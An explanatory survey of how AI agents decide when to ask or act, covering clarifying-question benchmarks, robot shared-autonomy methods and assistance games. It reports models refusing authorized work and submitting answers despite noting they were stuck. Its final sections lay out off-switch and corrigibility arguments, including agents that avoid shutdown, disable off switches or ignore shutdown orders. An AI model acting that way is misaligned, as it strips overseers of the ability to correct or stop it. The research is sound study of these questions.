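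The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a specific tool for it. If they are right, developers could make an existing model ask more often without retraining it.

### Noticing that something is missing

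An agent can ask only about the gaps it notices in a task, and many become apparent only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each by removing, obscuring or contradicting necessary details. For example, a user might want a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they have to be. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it couldn't. So making agents ask all their questions before they start wouldn't be enough.

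A language model plays a human colleague, who supplies a detail only if the agent's question is about one of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues score the questions by precision P, the share that are relevant, and recall R, the share of gaps that they resolve. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.8. Its Ask-F1 is only 0.145, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

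Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 0.22 and 0.58. Given all the details, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5%. On the programming tasks, the best result fell from 85% to about 10%.

These drops are partly due to the design, which requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently. It will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's actual result, even though such an agent asks about most of what it needs to know.

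The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing and worked from a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more missing information on the database tasks, but it asked broad questions, only 36% of which were relevant. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Training a model to recognize uncertainty won't necessarily fix Claude's problem, because the model also has to act on that uncertainty.

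Chat assistants have improved at asking clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on simulated requests that left out crucial information. Another model marked each reply out of ten, taking off points for faults such as asking about something unimportant. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score.

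Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether assistants leave major decisions, such as whether to quit a job, to the user even when the user asks them to decide. The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The assistants typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a decision. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a user can ask for a recommendation and still make up their own mind.

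### How training can discourage questions

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. Raters compare several possible replies to a message, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they preferred. But the raters usually see only the next reply, not how the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question looks incomplete beside a confident answer.

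Suppose ten people ask who won the football championship, and six mean soccer while four mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies six of them, while asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody yet, so raters who judge only the first reply will prefer the answer. Asking rates higher if each person can answer the question and see the next reply, because the assistant could then satisfy all ten.

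Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models asked so few clarifying questions because they were trained on ratings of single replies, and tested a different training method. For each question, they simulated users with different meanings in mind. Each user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered the original one. Training favoured whichever first reply led to the right answer for the most users, with ties going to the direct answer. Among models that always asked a question first, those trained this way scored about 4 to 6 points higher on a combined measure of finding the users' intended answers than those trained on ratings of single replies.

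A version that could choose whether to ask did so a little over half the time and scored lower than the one that always asked. The comparison is unfair to the selective version, though, because the score didn't subtract anything for the user's time.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer conversations and included a penalty for their length. After each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over these simulated continuations, of

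task success − length penalty + interactivity

Another model scores interactivity, or how well the assistant engages with the user. A question therefore earns a reward if the answer improves the final result enough to justify the extra reading and writing.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. Their best versions did 18.5% better on average at editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems than the same model prompted to ask questions. This is a relative improvement, and accuracy on the maths problems rose only from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a simulated user. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, so teaching a model when to ask works better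 than telling it to ask more.

In a 2026 experiment, Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding useful questions directly. The model gained 0.3 points for a question about one of the hidden gaps and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it apparently learned something general about when to ask.

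The size of these rewards determines when asking is worthwhile. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55. If p is the chance that a question is relevant, asking is worthwhile when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.15. A model that followed this reward exactly would ask even when a question had only a one-in-six chance of being relevant. That might be acceptable to someone whose agent is about to change a production database, but it would irritate someone who wants a quick chart. The training reward doesn't account for this difference, though Dong and colleagues' method could, because it weighs each question's value against its burden.

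### Asking too much and refusing authorized work

Needless questions waste the user's time and contribute to approval fatigue. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, between 43% and 74% of the models' questions had nothing to do with the hidden gaps. Some of these may have been reasonable questions that the designers hadn't thought of, since the simulated colleague could answer only questions about the gaps on its list.

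Pochampally measured how often models held back, whether by asking or refusing, when most annotators would have acted. The ten models did this in 19.4% to 29.0% of such judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the least likely to act without permission and the most likely to hold back unnecessarily, and GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the opposite extreme. But Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than GPT-OSS-120B, so a model can become better at judging when to act without becoming more cautious.

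Refusals were less common, at 2.1% to 9.2% of each model's judgments, but a majority of the annotators chose refusal in only one scenario. Two other models examined the reasons for 146 refusals by three OpenAI models and found that 41 were really about missing permission, which the agent could have requested and the user could have granted. Pochampally cites two other 2026 benchmarks with similar findings. In AgentBoundary, models often refused authorized actions that looked risky, and in SteerBench-Work they wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

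An agent may also be right to involve a person less. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model and a person share a small maze, each with their own piece, and try to get either piece to the target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model moved its own piece or gave the move to the person. When the person's route was shorter, three models that could solve mazes reliably gave the person the first move 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. When it wasn't, they almost always moved their own piece.

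A weaker model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone. It gave the person 60% to 65% of the moves, regardless of which of them was closer to the target. Judged only by how often it involved the person, it would look like the most cooperative of the four models. The study was small, and four of its authors played the human role, but it is a good reason not to judge an agent only by how often it asks questions.

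## Combining the operator's commands with the machine's

In the maze game that Li and colleagues used, the model and the person took turns. With a robot arm, however, the operator and the software can both steer at the same time, but the arm can make only one movement. Shared autonomy therefore needs a rule for combining their commands into one.

Operators need help partly because a joystick can't control all of an arm's movements at once. To place a gripper, the operator has to set its position in three dimensions and its orientation in three more, then open or close it. Many research arms have seven joints, but an ordinary joystick has only two axes, so without assistance the operator has to keep switching modes, perhaps using the stick to move the gripper sideways in one, raise it in another and turn the wrist in a third. Software that has inferred which cup the operator is reaching for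 can turn the wrist itself while the operator steers.

### Linear blending

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the machine's command and u is what the arm does. The machine's share, α, runs from 0 (full operator control) to 1 (full machine control). Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) call this method policy blending in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* and show that several earlier kinds of assistance are special cases of it.

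They propose that α should rise with the machine's confidence in the goal it has inferred. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, give one simple measure of confidence:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10.

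When the machine has the right goal, blending reduces the effect of the operator's steering errors. If the operator steers 20 degrees to the left of the cup and the machine steers straight at it at the same speed, an equal blend is 10 degrees off.

When the machine has the wrong goal, the same formula can move the arm away from the operator's target. Suppose the operator wants a cup on the right and pushes the joystick fully towards it, which gives a command of +1. The machine has picked a bottle on the left and commands −0.5. At α = 0.3, the arm moves at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = +0.55, which is slower than the operator asked for but in the right direction. At α = 0.8, it moves at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, away from the cup. The two commands cancel at α = 2/3, so the operator controls the direction only below that value. Above it, the operator can't correct the arm by pushing harder,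 because the joystick is already at its limit.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can't cause a permanent stall except in one contrived case, where the machine's command is always −k times the operator's and α always equals 1/(k + 1). In the example k is 0.5, which gives the same 2/3. The proof is only moderately reassuring, because it doesn't rule out an arm moving slowly towards the wrong object.

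In practice, the operator's resistance usually helps. Pushing away from the bottle is evidence that the operator doesn't want it, so the machine's confidence falls and α falls with it. This fails if the machine measures d from the robot's hand, because the hand's drift towards the bottle then raises the machine's confidence that the operator wants it.

A designer can also cap α. If the machine's command is never larger than the operator's largest possible command, any α below 0.5 guarantees that a full push of the joystick determines the direction. The cap also limits the help available to people who can't push the joystick very far, who may need it most.

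### Timid and aggressive help

To find out how strong the help should be, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students guide a robot arm with body movements tracked by a camera. The table always held two objects, and the target was the farther one. In the timid mode, the machine's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before reaching full control. In the aggressive mode, the machine took full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also varied how hard the object was to reach and whether the machine started with the right goal.

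A task took about 28 seconds on average. Starting with the wrong goal added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall. The overall figure is misleading because the machine was wrong in half the trials by design. When it was right and the object was hard to reach, the aggressive mode was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the machine is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong guess wastes about five times as much time as a right one saves (0.84/0.16 = 5.25).

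People mostly preferred the faster mode. When the machine had the right goal, everyone favoured aggressive help on hard tasks. Opinions were split on easy tasks, where some people chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. When the machine had the wrong goal, people clearly preferred timid help.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one, users preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest, but the task was a complex motion-planning problem. In another, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping objects, where automation saved little time.

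In a shorter account of the study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa add that besides losing time, participants who had seen the robot choose wrongly stopped trusting the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. Eight students are too few to establish the break-even point, which would also vary with the task. The asymmetry between right and wrong guesses is probably more general, because an operator has to notice and undo a wrong movement before starting again.

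### Problems with averaging

Blending can fail even when the machine guesses the operator's goal correctly. Suppose a vase stands between the hand and the cup, and the operator steers left around it while the machine steers right. Both routes are safe, but an equal blend of the two commands sends the hand straight into the vase. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) identifies this as a basic weakness of linear blending, which allows for only one good route at a time and can't ensure that the operator will choose it.

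The operator may also want something that isn't on the machine's list of goals. Suppose the list contains the cup and the bottle, but the operator is reaching for a spoon. The movement so far has an extra cost of 6 if the goal is the cup and 8 if it is the bottle. With β = 1 and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the cup a probability of 0.88 because it fits the movement better than the bottle does, even though someone who wanted the cup would hardly ever move that way. A blend based on this probability would pull the arm firmly towards the cup.

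*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) avoids this by estimating β separately for each goal. If β is very low even for the best-fitting goal, the operator's movements look almost random as attempts to reach it, so the system leaves control with the operator.

Using the same α for every part of a movement is also crude. An operator might steer well sideways but need a lot of help turning the wrist. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for correcting a robot's learned policy while it runs, gives separate weights to horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. The person's share of each rises when their command differs from the policy's, when the policy is uncertain or when they push hard. The weights change gradually to give the person time to adjust.

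### Helping before the goal is certain

Blending usually starts by picking the most likely goal and gives little help until the machine is confident. That can take a while, as it did when people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food. But some movements are useful whichever goal is right. If the cup and the bottle are both at the back of the table, the arm can start moving forward at once.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat the goal as a hidden part of the situation and choose the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

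expected cost of action a = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

The sum runs over the possible goals. b(g) is the goal belief, and Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for goal g.

Suppose the cost is the distance left to travel. The cup is 30 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, and the bottle is 30 ahead and 10 to the right. The arm can move 10 centimetres, either straight ahead or directly towards the cup.

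| Movement | Distance left to the cup | Distance left to the bottle | Expected distance, belief in cup 0.5 | Expected distance, belief in cup 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | **22.4 cm** | 22.4 cm |
| Towards the cup | 21.6 cm | 24.4 cm | 23.0 cm | **21.9 cm** |

At a belief of 0.5, the system moves straight ahead, which brings it about 9 centimetres closer to both objects. At 0.9, it heads for the cup. If the hand is directly between the two objects, no movement helps with both, so the system has to help more as its confidence grows, much as it does in blending.

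Finding the best action exactly is too hard, because the system would have to consider everything it might learn from the operator's future commands. Hindsight optimization instead assumes that the system will know the goal for certain after the next step. The system can then solve the problem separately for each goal and average the results. Because it assumes the goal will soon be known, it never moves the arm just to find out more about the goal. Javdani and colleagues consider that acceptable because the operator keeps giving commands anyway. The objective also includes a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

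They compared this method with a blend on a real robot arm. Ten people with experience in robotics, but not with this system, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The new method was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and needed significantly less input (p = 0.021). Yet people rated their wish to use it at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the blend. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the blend) to 7 (the new method), they averaged 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, but both favored the blend.

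The participants knew that they had been faster with the new method. One said that it took more practice and then saved time, but still disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. The arm could start moving before the operator touched the joystick. One participant who liked the method let it do most of the work and never steered along one of the axes, because the arm was already moving in that direction towards all three objects. Those who preferred the blend often pushed against the new method's assistance, though at least one of them still finished faster with it.

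The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight optimization, because the blend used the distance-based measure of confidence and gave no help at the start. A blend with a better measure might have narrowed the gap in speed. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues reported in 2017 that hindsight optimization again beat systems that predict a goal before acting. They also applied it to people and robots working side by side, where it reduced waiting and collisions.

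### Letting uncertainty set the machine's share

The 2026 system that infers goals from gaze and joystick movements (*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*) also takes every goal into account. It sets the machine's authority from the entropy of its belief about the goal, the same measure of uncertainty that active learning uses to choose examples. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value gives Ĥ, which ranges from 0 when the system is certain of the goal to 1 when every goal is equally likely.

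Model predictive control plans a short way ahead, here ten steps, and picks the movements with the lowest total cost. Leaving out rotation, the cost of being at a position is

Ĥ × (squared distance from where the operator is steering) + (1 − Ĥ) × Σ b(g) × (squared distance from goal g)

If six objects are equally likely to be the one the operator wants, Ĥ is 1 and the operator has full authority. If one object has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.02 each, Ĥ is 0.27 and the machine has 73% of the authority.

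When the two distances have equal weight, as in the experiment, the formula's lowest-cost position is a linear blend with α = 1 − Ĥ. The machine's side of the blend is the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the system has ruled out four of the six objects and rates the other two as equally likely. Ĥ is then 0.39, so the machine gets 61% of the authority and pulls towards the midpoint between the two objects. This helps while the hand is far from the objects but not once it is close. The main difference from ordinary blending is that the planner also obeys limits on speed and on the distance from known obstacles, so the blend shouldn't cause a collision with one.

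Twenty people used the system to pick three items from a container in a set order, steering with a game controller while watching a screen. The researchers compared it with two other methods based on model predictive control. One weighted the possible targets by distance. The other left the operator in control until the hand was near the target and then finished the approach, but it had to be given the target in advance.

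| | Uncertainty-based | Distance-weighted | Target known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 24.7 s | 11.2 s |
| Distance the hand travelled | 0.47 m | 2.37 m | 0.84 m |
| Amount of joystick input | 19.7 | 108.1 | 49.8 |
| "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) | 5.65 | 3.10 | 5.80 |

All the differences in time, distance and input were significant. People gave up much more control with the uncertainty-based method, where the machine's average share was 68%, than with the method that knew the target, where it was 23%, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly.

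The system took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in a target, more than half of the 4.4 seconds per item. It could still help before then, because its authority grows gradually as its uncertainty falls. But the task suited the system, because there were only six known objects and people had practised the same task beforehand. The objects were also close together in the container, which makes the task particularly hard for the distance-weighted method. The study had no condition without assistance and none without gaze, so we can't tell from it how much the eye tracker contributed.

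### Learning to correct the operator

All these methods need a list of goals, and a drone pilot looking for a place to land may not have one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network that works without such a list. The network receives the sensor readings and the pilot's command, and estimates the long-term reward of each action the machine could take. Part of the reward is known in advance, such as a penalty for crashing. The pilot supplies the rest, for example by indicating at the end whether the landing succeeded.

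The system discards actions whose estimates are too low and takes the remaining one closest to the pilot's command. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would often ignore the pilot, who then couldn't learn from what each command does. Suppose the pilot in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small spacecraft, steers left without firing the main engine. The network's estimate is 2 for that action, 7 for steering left with the main engine and 9 for steering right with it. If the cutoff is 5, the system steers left and fires the engine, which prevents a crash and keeps the pilot's direction. The user can change the cutoff to get more or less help.

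In tests, 12 people playing the game had substantially more successful landings and fewer crashes with the method, and four people also tried it with a real quadrotor. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice, so the network must do much of it with simulated pilots and may learn to correct mistakes that real people don't make.

In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), the network produces a correction that the system adds to the pilot's command. Training keeps the correction as small as possible while meeting a general requirement such as not crashing. A good command should therefore pass through almost unchanged, whereas a linear blend with a fixed α alters every command that differs from the machine's. *AvE* (2020) adds a reward for "empowerment", a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. A tumbling lander responds poorly to any command,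 so this reward favours keeping it steady and leaves the choice of landing place open.

A third approach needs no reward at all, only recordings of skilled behaviour. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise. Theirs removes noise from actions. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on recordings of good performance, such as safe landings at many different places.
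2. Take the operator's command and add noise to it for some number of steps.
3. Have the model remove the noise over the same number of steps, which pulls the command towards actions that appear in the recordings.

The amount of noise plays the role of α. After a few steps, the noisy command might be 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times random noise, so most of the operator's intention survives and the model makes a modest correction. With the maximum amount of noise, almost nothing of the command is left, and the model produces a skilled action unrelated to what the operator wanted. Yoneda and colleagues bound how far the result can differ from the command, using a method from Meng and colleagues' work on turning sketches into realistic images. The bound holds with high probability and grows with the amount of noise.

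The operator doesn't have to choose from a list, because a command that leans left will usually end up near recorded actions that also lean left. The recordings still limit what the system can help with. If none of them shows a landing in the crater the operator has chosen, the model will pull the craft towards somewhere else. Removing noise step by step is also slow for live control. *FlashBack* (2025) speeds this up with a consistency model, a variant that can remove noise in far fewer steps.

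### Steering a pretrained robot model

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They have learned many skills, but they often fail when an object is in an unfamiliar place. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine such a model's movements with an operator's commands, without retraining the model or changing how it works. Whenever the operator isn't steering, the model has full control. When the operator does steer, one of three rules sets the model's share α:

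- Takeover sets it to 0, so the operator has full control.
- Equal blending sets it to 0.5.
- The agreement rule sets it to 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Under the agreement rule, the model's share is 0.998 when both commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed. In the earlier example, with the operator at +1 and the machine at −0.5, the arm moves at almost +1, whereas equal blending would give +0.25. The agreement rule therefore protects against a model that is confident but wrong, which a rule based on the model's own confidence can't do.

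The angle doesn't depend on how hard the operator pushes, so an operator who pushes gently to continue in the same direction more slowly still leaves the model with 99.8% of the control. Letting go gives the model full control. To slow the arm down, the operator has to push against it.

Fourteen people tried all three rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. They stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, where 100 is the highest workload.

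| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm | Time the operator steered, real arm | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45% | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43% | 41.2 |

With the real arm, operators did significantly better under all three rules than they did alone. A model that succeeded only 8% of the time by itself roughly doubled people's success, presumably because it could do parts of the task well and people could get it past the parts where it failed. In simulation, only the agreement rule was significantly better than the operator alone. Equal blending didn't help there, probably because one task required people to steer directly against the model for a long time, and opposite commands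 nearly cancel out when blended equally.

People had only three minutes to practise in each new environment, and judging depth through a webcam is hard, so these results may overstate the benefit for skilled operators. In ten other simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time alone and 92.6% to 97.4% of the time with the three rules. But with the rules, successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46, and the expert had to steer for at most 30% of the steps.

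Zhou and colleagues also compared the agreement rule with two methods that steer a model internally, by changing how it generates movements. Across 34 simulated tasks, the agreement rule succeeded 93% of the time and the other two 66% and 80%. But a person made corrections throughout when the agreement rule was used, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of live human input than of where to apply it.

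### Feeling in control

Zhou and colleagues also visited a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who operated the arm at home with large joysticks, using his remaining shoulder movement. With the real arm, the three rules cut his completion time by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. He still ranked steering without assistance first, both in simulation and with the real arm. His workload score with the real arm was 27.5 without assistance and between 36.7 and 44.2 with it.

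He was very experienced with robot arms but had no training with the new rules, so he might have come to like them. He is only one person, but Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some also preferred keeping control to performing as well as possible. A designer who looked only at completion times would have chosen the wrong method for these users.

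Even so, people don't seem to mind the machine having a large share of control in itself. They felt in control when the uncertainty-based system had 68% of the authority. The complaints in Javdani and colleagues' study were about unexpected movements. The uncertainty-based system starts with the operator in full control and takes over more as it infers the goal from the operator's gaze and steering, so its help may feel like a response to the operator. No experiment has compared the two methods directly.

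The amount of help can also vary separately from how intrusive it is. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) compared three rules for setting the machine's share of control. People took much longer with the rule that gave the most help than with the one they liked best, which they found less helpful but friendlier.

Some systems try to help only when the operator would welcome it. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the operator's emotional state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. If signs of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness persist for a second, the machine takes over one of the robot's two arms for part of the task. In a study with 30 people, this increased the time operators spent in focused or happy states by up to 39.7% compared with manual control, while task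 performance and sense of agency stayed about the same.

Ratings of control can be unreliable evidence because people can be wrong about who is steering. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realizing that it had taken over, and thought that it matched their own movements very well. This did no harm, since the robot had the right goal. If it had changed course, they would have had to notice that they weren't in control before they could respond. This is hard to notice when the movements are blended, because the operator sees only the combined result, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*. Their system makes the arm harder to move in directions that don't match the inferred goal, so that the operator can feel the disagreement.

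## Assistance games: planning to help someone whose goal is unknown

Hindsight optimization moves a robot arm by averaging over the goals its operator might have, but it treats the operator's way of steering as fixed. People adapt to their assistants, for instance by exaggerating a movement to make their goal obvious. An assistance game is a formal model of both the operator's and the assistant's choices.

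It has two players, a person and an assistant, who share a reward. The reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start. The assistant has a goal belief over the possible values of θ and tries to make the total reward as high as it can on average.

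In 2014, Fern and colleagues published an early version of the assistance game that modeled the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modeled the person as a second player, who can choose an action partly to teach the assistant.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. But a robot that expects the person to choose this way will take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the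 robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.

The rules contain no separate reward for teaching. The person teaches because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share, which also gives the robot a reason to learn. It should watch the person, because their choices carry information about θ. It should ask a question if the likely improvement to its work outweighs the burden of asking. If the person switches off the staple machine, the robot should treat that as evidence about θ too and change its plan.

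Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching a robot by demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals. Demonstrations designed to teach led to significantly better results than demonstrations that simply scored well. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real users would know.

Finding the best pair of strategies is also hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the calculation is still too slow to run during use. The same paper cites a concern that a robot may go wrong if it treats a person's actions as deliberate lessons when the person isn't trying to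 teach. For example, it might interpret the person's detour around a plate as a signal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn good strategies over repeated rounds, though real people are unlikely to follow a prescribed learning method.

### The off-switch argument

Under this model, an assistant can have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

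Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If an infallible person decides, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Disabling the off switch would lower the expected value from 6 to 2. If the machine instead assigned probability 1 to the action being worth 2, then by its estimate the person's decision could add nothing, and would lose 2 if the person wrongly stopped it.

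Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1 this is 5, still well above 2. Once e exceeds 0.4, the machine does better on average by acting without permission. The threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the machine were 99% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

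The kind of mistake the reviewer makes also matters. Someone with severe approval fatigue might approve every action, good or bad. Deferring to that person is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and any delay makes acting the better choice. The strength of the argument for deferring therefore depends on how often real reviewers miss dangerous actions.

Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose poorly what to propose.

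The argument also depends on the person knowing at least as much as the machine about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent following the best strategy sometimes avoids shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. For instance, an agent may know that some files are duplicates because it has checked, but a user who hasn't checked would stop it from deleting them. Limited communication between the two can even make the agent defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. Two of these are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly.

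### Wrong priors and assistants that become certain

An assistant can learn what someone wants only if its model includes that goal as a possibility. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey them. With a correct model, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

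Suppose a kitchen robot's model includes price and cooking time but not allergies. If someone with a peanut allergy tells it to throw away a cheap, quick peanut sauce, the order looks like a mistake, so the robot might keep the sauce. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than fully obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well.

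Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest that a robot should obey all orders at first and check whether they fit its model. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such checks rely on other parts of the software being right. A robot that can't tell two actions apart may appear to predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong action. In Carey's main example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. In half of those cases, the robot calculates a gain of 54 from an action that really loses 50. It then ignores an order to shut down, because the action looks good whatever the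 person's preferences are. This happens 5% of the time, which makes the average loss 2.5 over all cases. Since the person can never gain more than 2, they are worse off on average if they use the robot.

Forcing the machine to obey the shutdown order raises the expected result to 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid situations where the button works if it can, because it calculates that it would lose the 54 if it were shut down. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the machine has no incentive to remove, and thinks designers could build one within an assistance game.

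Another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns an assistant that has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument. In the off-switch example, the machine might disable the switch, study the person until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide. It would calculate that this was worth 6, more than deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility as a limitation of their model.

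The machine ends up doing what the person wants if it learns the right preferences, but a wrong learning rule makes it confident in the wrong goal, and it then has no further reason to defer. In the article's example, a machine that makes paperclips takes people's preferences into account only when choosing the paperclips' colour. When people try to stop it, it asks for their favourite colour and keeps making paperclips.

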